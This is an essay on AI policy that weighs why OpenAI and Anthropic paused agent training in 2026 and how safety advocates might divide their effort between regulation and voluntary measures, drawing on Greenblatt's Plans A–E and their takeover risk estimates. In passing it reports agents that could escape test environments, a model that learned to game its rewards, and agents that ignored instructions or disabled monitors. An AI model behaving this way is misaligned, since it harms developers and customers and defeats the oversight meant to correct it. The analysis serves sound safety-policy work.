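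The companies may also have wanted to persuade politicians that new rules were unnecessary. If so, they would have had reason to announce their pauses quickly. But OpenAI announced its first pause, which lasted two weeks, only after it had ended. Anthropic revealed its training pause after most of the training had restarted, and the public learned of OpenAI's September pause about five days after it began. Fear of regulation may therefore explain the announcements better than it explains the decisions to pause, unless the companies had told officials privately.

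Another, simpler explanation is that a developer doesn't want uncontrolled agents on its own computers. An agent that can leave a test environment might damage the company's systems, expose its secrets or spoil an expensive training run.

Anthropic's behavior before the incidents supports this. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for roughly a month, and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards the model could earn by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic did this before the July disclosures and while the White House was hostile to regulation. It was also protecting its own models and customers' data, so it had commercial as well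 as safety reasons to act.

This makes the pauses less reassuring about whether companies will hold back risky agents from release. A company has a strong private reason to contain an agent that threatens its own network, but a weaker one to withhold an agent that would mostly harm strangers. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI will sometimes withhold such an agent, but it may also have had a commercial reason, since customers might have rejected an agent that ignored its instructions.

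### Why the timing can't settle the cause

California's lawsuit and the midterm results did not cause the pauses, which had already ended, though the companies may have anticipated both. If OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after 11 days, its September pause began around September 20, five days before it disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. News reports had placed the pause just after that disclosure.

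The remaining explanations mostly predict the same behavior. Suppose someone thinks fear of lawsuits and concern about safety are equally likely to have been OpenAI's main motive, and that either would lead to a pause 90 percent of the time. After learning that OpenAI paused, they should still consider the two motives equally likely.

There is no good comparison group either. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other, but Anthropic began its investigation because of OpenAI's disclosure, so the pauses are not independent cases. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have responded to the same attack without state lawsuits, European fines or a planned share sale. Most of what the public knows about the pauses comes from the companies themselves.

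Only evidence about the decisions themselves could better distinguish between the motives. In the example above, suppose the board's minutes discussed lawsuits at length, and that such minutes were 60 percent likely if fear of lawsuits was the main reason and 15 percent likely if safety was. The odds that fear of lawsuits was the main reason would then rise from even to four to one.

The most useful records would be:

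- Minutes of the companies' boards and safety committees from July to September, particularly any that compare a short pause with a longer one or estimate the cost of each.
- Insurers' renewal terms and letters, which would show whether cover depended on new precautions.
- Drafts of the share prospectuses and the questions that banks asked while preparing them.
- The Federal Trade Commission's first demands for information, with the dates on which the companies received them.
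- Internal messages in which researchers asked for a pause or managers resisted one.

California's suit could bring some of these to light through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Congress may do so sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and from January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas.

Even these records would tend to understate how much legal risk mattered, because a company can usually withhold its lawyers' confidential advice in court. If the minutes of a meeting never mention a lawsuit, that would be weak evidence that nobody there was thinking about one.

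## How strategy changes if regulation cannot be relied on

The pauses of 2026 mostly lasted days or weeks, and the companies could end them whenever they liked. Anyone who wants stronger restraints on risky agents has to divide their effort between rules that governments may never pass and work that would help even without those rules.

### Greenblatt's plans, from the most political will to the least

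*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by the political will they require, including will inside AI companies as well as governments. More will allows more time for safety research. Much of that time comes from a lead, which is how long a company or country could slow down before its competitors caught up.

| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time gained | Safety work |
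|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Very large investment in safety while AI improves slowly |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Work on unintended goals, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside an unwilling company | No dependable lead | Reducing risk with limited computing power, getting safety research out of AI systems, preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
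| E | Almost nobody | None | Very little, so the priority is to raise political will |

A handoff is the point where people let AI systems do nearly all the work of developing and checking their successors.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 75 percent under Plan E and 45 percent with roughly today's level of effort. If these guesses are about right, even today's modest effort removes about 30 percentage points of risk. He advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the leaders and staff of AI companies. Since Plan A would reduce the risk much more, this advice makes sense only if Plan A is unlikely or hard to bring about.

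The most detailed version of Plan A is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project, which produced it, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, each government would let the other inspect the data centers that hold its AI chips.

The essay also explains why the plan lasts about ten years and not fifty. International agreements tend to break down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The scenario projects that inspectors will find 98.5 percent of existing chips, but a country that hid the rest could gain a dangerous advantage after a little over a decade. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so eventually nobody could monitor all the computers capable of it. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, which lists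 Greenblatt among the six authors, one commenter suspected that much of the scenario was too "out there" to persuade anyone in government.

Plan C doesn't depend on government, but its supporters don't expect it to be safe. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes notes by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen on what a responsible company should do with a lead of one to twelve months. The company's leaders would have to accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen call an AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome," and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the plan recommends. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2040*, thinks researchers could probably learn to give advanced AI the goals they intend, but not in three months, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

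So the company would also use its lead to gain more time. For example, it could have its AI systems develop ways to verify an international agreement or demonstrate the dangers to governments. If this worked, the world might move from Plan C to Plan B or even Plan A.

Outside restraints can lengthen or shorten the most careful developer's lead. Suppose that lead is six months. A lawsuit that delays only that developer by two months cuts the lead to four, but an audit law that delays every developer by two months leaves it at six and gives everyone two more months for safety work. Supporters of Plan C should therefore prefer restraints that apply to the whole industry. They should also worry about foreign competitors that American rules don't cover.

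The kind of small team Plan D depends on may not last. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. One of them believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, though this is only one side's account. Employees have more influence when many of them agree. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation, amid strong objections from staff.

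### Whittlestone's advice for dealing with uninterested governments

Whittlestone writes for people who try to influence governments from outside, and recommends three paths:

- Raise political interest by giving politicians or the public better arguments and information. She thinks this can work but has limits. Segerie and Leicht disagree about whether a lack of information is the problem at all.
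- Take the level of interest as fixed, and look for measures that reduce AI risk while serving aims politicians already have. Her examples are AI-assisted vaccine development, which could protect people from engineered diseases, government monitoring of AI capabilities, and preparation for crises such as cyberattacks on power or water systems.
- Prepare for the next rise in interest by writing blueprints for regulation that could not pass today.

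She insists that the overlap with politicians' other aims must be real. An advocate who falsely presents a safety rule as an economic policy may win one vote but will find it harder to get politicians to listen the next time.

Measures that serve other aims should survive a change of government, since the new government shares those aims. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) describes a meeting of legislators and experts on similar "no-regrets" actions. But most of Whittlestone's examples limit the damage from an accident and would not delay the release of an agent whose safety is in doubt. A good backup system helps a hospital cope when an agent disables its monitors, but it gives the developer no more reason to test the agent. Government monitoring comes closest to slowing a release, because a buyer or a court can use the findings.

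She would like advocates to follow all three paths at once, but admits that any single organization would be unlikely to manage it. Someone who publicly accuses a government of ignoring a catastrophe may also not be the best person to help it plan a vaccine program, so different groups should probably take different paths.

### What companies, buyers and investors can do without new laws

Experts were already pessimistic about federal action in early 2025. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports how 24 American specialists rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and their doubts grew from round to round. The paper concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term and that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures.

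In June 2026, Cibralic and colleagues looked for voluntary steps that businesses and civil society could take under existing laws and market conditions. They distinguished the minimum steps each organization could take alone from further steps that need coordination.

They give the most demanding tasks to frontier developers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes. These could set up a separate AI risk department, give staff a formal way to raise concerns with senior managers, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A smaller business could start by making one executive responsible, listing where it uses AI, sorting those uses by risk, and ensuring a person can overrule the system in important decisions.

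Investors, like purchasers and insurers, could reward careful developers. An investor could ask for a safety case before buying shares, just as it asks for audited accounts. Unions, charities, employers and professional bodies could retrain workers, help communities recover from AI-related shocks and give the public reliable information. This work may prevent a lot of suffering, but it wouldn't restrain developers.

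In the study's tabletop exercises, participants acted out decisions in an invented situation. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who should call whom in a crisis, but it can't show what a company would do with a billion dollars of real revenue at stake. Interviewees may also describe their own organizations too generously. The researchers call their findings "early," and their method can't establish how many companies will take these steps or how much risk they would remove.

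### Dividing effort when political will is uncertain

Suppose an organization can either write a blueprint for licensing frontier agents or work on liability and technical standards. The blueprint is worth 10 if political will turns out to be strong and nothing otherwise, while the work on liability and standards is worth 3 in both cases. These numbers are invented and could measure anything the organization cares about.

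If *p* is the chance of strong political will, the blueprint is worth 10 × *p* on average. It beats the work on liability and standards only if 10 × *p* is greater than 3, so *p* has to be above 30 percent.

The November elections should have raised most people's estimate of *p*, but the size of the increase depends on Congress and Trump. To override a veto, the Democrats would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if no Democrat defected.

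The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks the defeat will make Republican senators more willing to defy Trump and help end debate on such a bill. He thinks it could also persuade Trump to sign something he would have rejected a year earlier, though he admits nothing about Trump is certain.

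National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, predicting hearings and narrower bills. It warns that vetoes, the 60-vote rule and disagreements among Democrats may keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 election. Some Democrats want NIST to write standards, while others would charter AI companies as the government charters banks. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, also expect the party to split, because many different kinds of Democrats won. The ballot measures on data centers don't settle whether AI regulation will pass. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

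The table turns these views into invented probabilities. Neither Hashim nor the National Law Review gives any figures.

| View | Congress passes a licensing law | Trump signs it, if it passes | Chance of strong will | Average worth of the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 20% | 40% | 8% | 0.8 |
| After it, if Trump hasn't changed | 60% | 40% | 24% | 2.4 |
| After it, closer to Hashim | 70% | 60% | 42% | 4.2 |
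| After it, closer to the National Law Review | 40% | 30% | 12% | 1.2 |

In the second row, the election triples the chance of strong will, but work on liability and standards still scores higher than the blueprint, at 3 to 2.4. With a 60 percent chance in Congress, the blueprint scores higher only if Trump is more likely than not to sign. So in December 2026, evidence about Trump's intentions is more useful to this organization than another poll of voters.

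Few organizations have to put everything into one project, and the first team on a project usually achieves more than the second. A blueprint can therefore be worth funding with one team even when it isn't worth the whole budget. Suppose a second team would raise the blueprint's worth under strong will from 10 to only 12, and the worth of the liability and standards work from 3 to 5. At a 24 percent chance of strong will, two teams on liability and standards produce 5, while one team on each project produces 2.4 + 3 = 5.4. Splitting the teams is better whenever the chance is above 20 percent.

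People who disagree about strategy often disagree more about the payoff of preparing for strong political will than about how likely it is. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* thinks the situation is so dire that people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely strokes of luck, such as a sudden surge of political will. If the blueprint were worth 100 under strong will, writing it would be the better choice at any chance above 3 percent. But the payoff should count only the improvement this particular blueprint makes, which is much less than 100 if somebody else has already written a good one.

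### Why the blueprint has to come first

A blueprint that isn't ready when the chance comes is worth nothing, even if political will is strong. If there's only a 50 percent chance of finishing it in time, its expected value falls to 5 × *p*, and it is the better choice only if strong political will is more than 60 percent likely.

The time available may be short. Congress may vote within months, as Hashim expects, or attention may soon move to the 2028 presidential race, as the National Law Review expects. In either case, an organization that started in January and needed a year would probably be too late. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Whittlestone similarly thinks an AI accident or a startling new ability could suddenly raise interest.

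Congress had a "plethora" of legislative ideas in the weeks before the election, according to Hashim and Irwin. The means to carry them out are scarcer, such as tests that a licensing agency could use and people who know how to run them. An international agreement would need even more preparation, even if politicians could agree on it within days. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for monitoring data centers would take one to two years to get ready.

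A blueprint written for 2027 might still be useful in 2029, under another president, but less so, because developers would have released two more years of agents and its tests might be out of date. A group that expects to wait should therefore concentrate on the parts that stay relevant longer, such as who has the power to stop a release and how a company can appeal.

### What follows for legislators, funders, researchers and boards

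From January, Democratic committee leaders can hold hearings and demand documents, neither of which needs Trump's signature. They have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that they will ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterward. Public answers would also help courts and insurers.

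Legislators should write bills whose parts can pass separately. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable NIST safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. If the package fails, incident reporting could still pass in a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense bill. Some measures already have Republican support. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue. Legislators should also check that no compromise removes both state law and injury claims.

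Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver. State legislators have even less reason to wait, because their work can influence Congress and continues even if Congress fails. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of California's and Colorado's AI laws, both won seats in the House.

A funder can prepare for several possible futures at once, which a single researcher or legislator usually can't. It can pay for one good blueprint, several kinds of work that help without new laws, and a reserve to spend quickly if political will rises. It should also check what others already fund, because a first set of tests that insurers could use is probably worth more than yet another paper calling for licensing.

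The effect of political spending is harder to judge. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Yet Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First, which favors stricter rules, spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won. These records aren't comparable, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. NDTV Profit adds that a determined opponent can block or weaken a federal law much more easily than advocates can pass one. This gives funders who want regulation a reason to spend some of their money defending existing restraints.

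A safety researcher should favor methods that an unwilling company might use. *Ten people on the inside* recommends working now on techniques that need only a small budget. If an irresponsible company is ahead, the paper advises researchers at more careful companies to produce work that the leader can adopt, even if that means doing less about the risks of their own products. If several companies are level and some are irresponsible, the paper advises researchers inside an irresponsible one to concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe, since researchers elsewhere can do the work that benefits everyone.

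Research can still help even if Segerie is right that political will is the main bottleneck, because a safety measure that uses 1 percent of a company's computing power needs much less political will than one that uses 20 percent.

Before a particular release is at stake, a company's board should decide how much delay it would accept. It could, for example, commit the company to give up two months of a four-month lead if an agent fails specified tests. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses a more drastic choice, in which a leading company stops improving its models, lets competitors overtake it and puts all its resources into safety. The size of the sacrifice would make it a convincing signal to governments, but Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly resist it, and competitors might ignore the safety research.

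Most boards will find ordinary precautions easier to accept. The National Law Review advises companies to keep a list of safety incidents and make sure their public statements match their internal records. It also advises them to review which documents they keep and which their lawyers can withhold, which a company could do to hide a danger as easily as to organize its files. In a paper on international competition in AI, RAND suggests that good risk management could become a strategic advantage as damaging incidents become more common. That is plausible mainly in markets where customers can tell a safe agent from a doubtful one.

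### Do substitutes weaken the case for regulation?

Work on liability, insurance and voluntary standards may make regulation less likely, because a politician who would rather not regulate can cite it as proof that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The September accord may already have this effect, because it lets the White House claim progress without a law. These substitutes also compete with regulation for the same small group of experts and funders.

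Supporters of substitutes can reply that much of their work would be useful to a regulator. A licensing agency would need tests and auditors, and Europe's delays show what happens when standards aren't ready. Work on liability can also become legislation. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, which resembles the duty Ramakrishnan wants judges to recognize. On this view, liability and standards should be worth more than the 3 they get in the example when political will is strong, because they make the blueprint easier to carry out.

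This reply is persuasive for substitutes that leave room for stricter rules later. It is much less persuasive when developers get something in return for accepting the substitute, such as Ball's liability shield or the FRONTIER Act's preemption. Advocates could refuse such an exchange until the substitute is working. For example, they could insist that preemption begin only after licensed verifiers have audited every large developer.

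Advocates can also say what a substitute for regulation doesn't do. An insurer can cover $50 million of damage without showing that an agent is safe, and an auditor can check a company's paperwork without testing its agent. If advocates state these limits each time, a legislator will find it harder to cite their work as a reason to vote against a licensing law.
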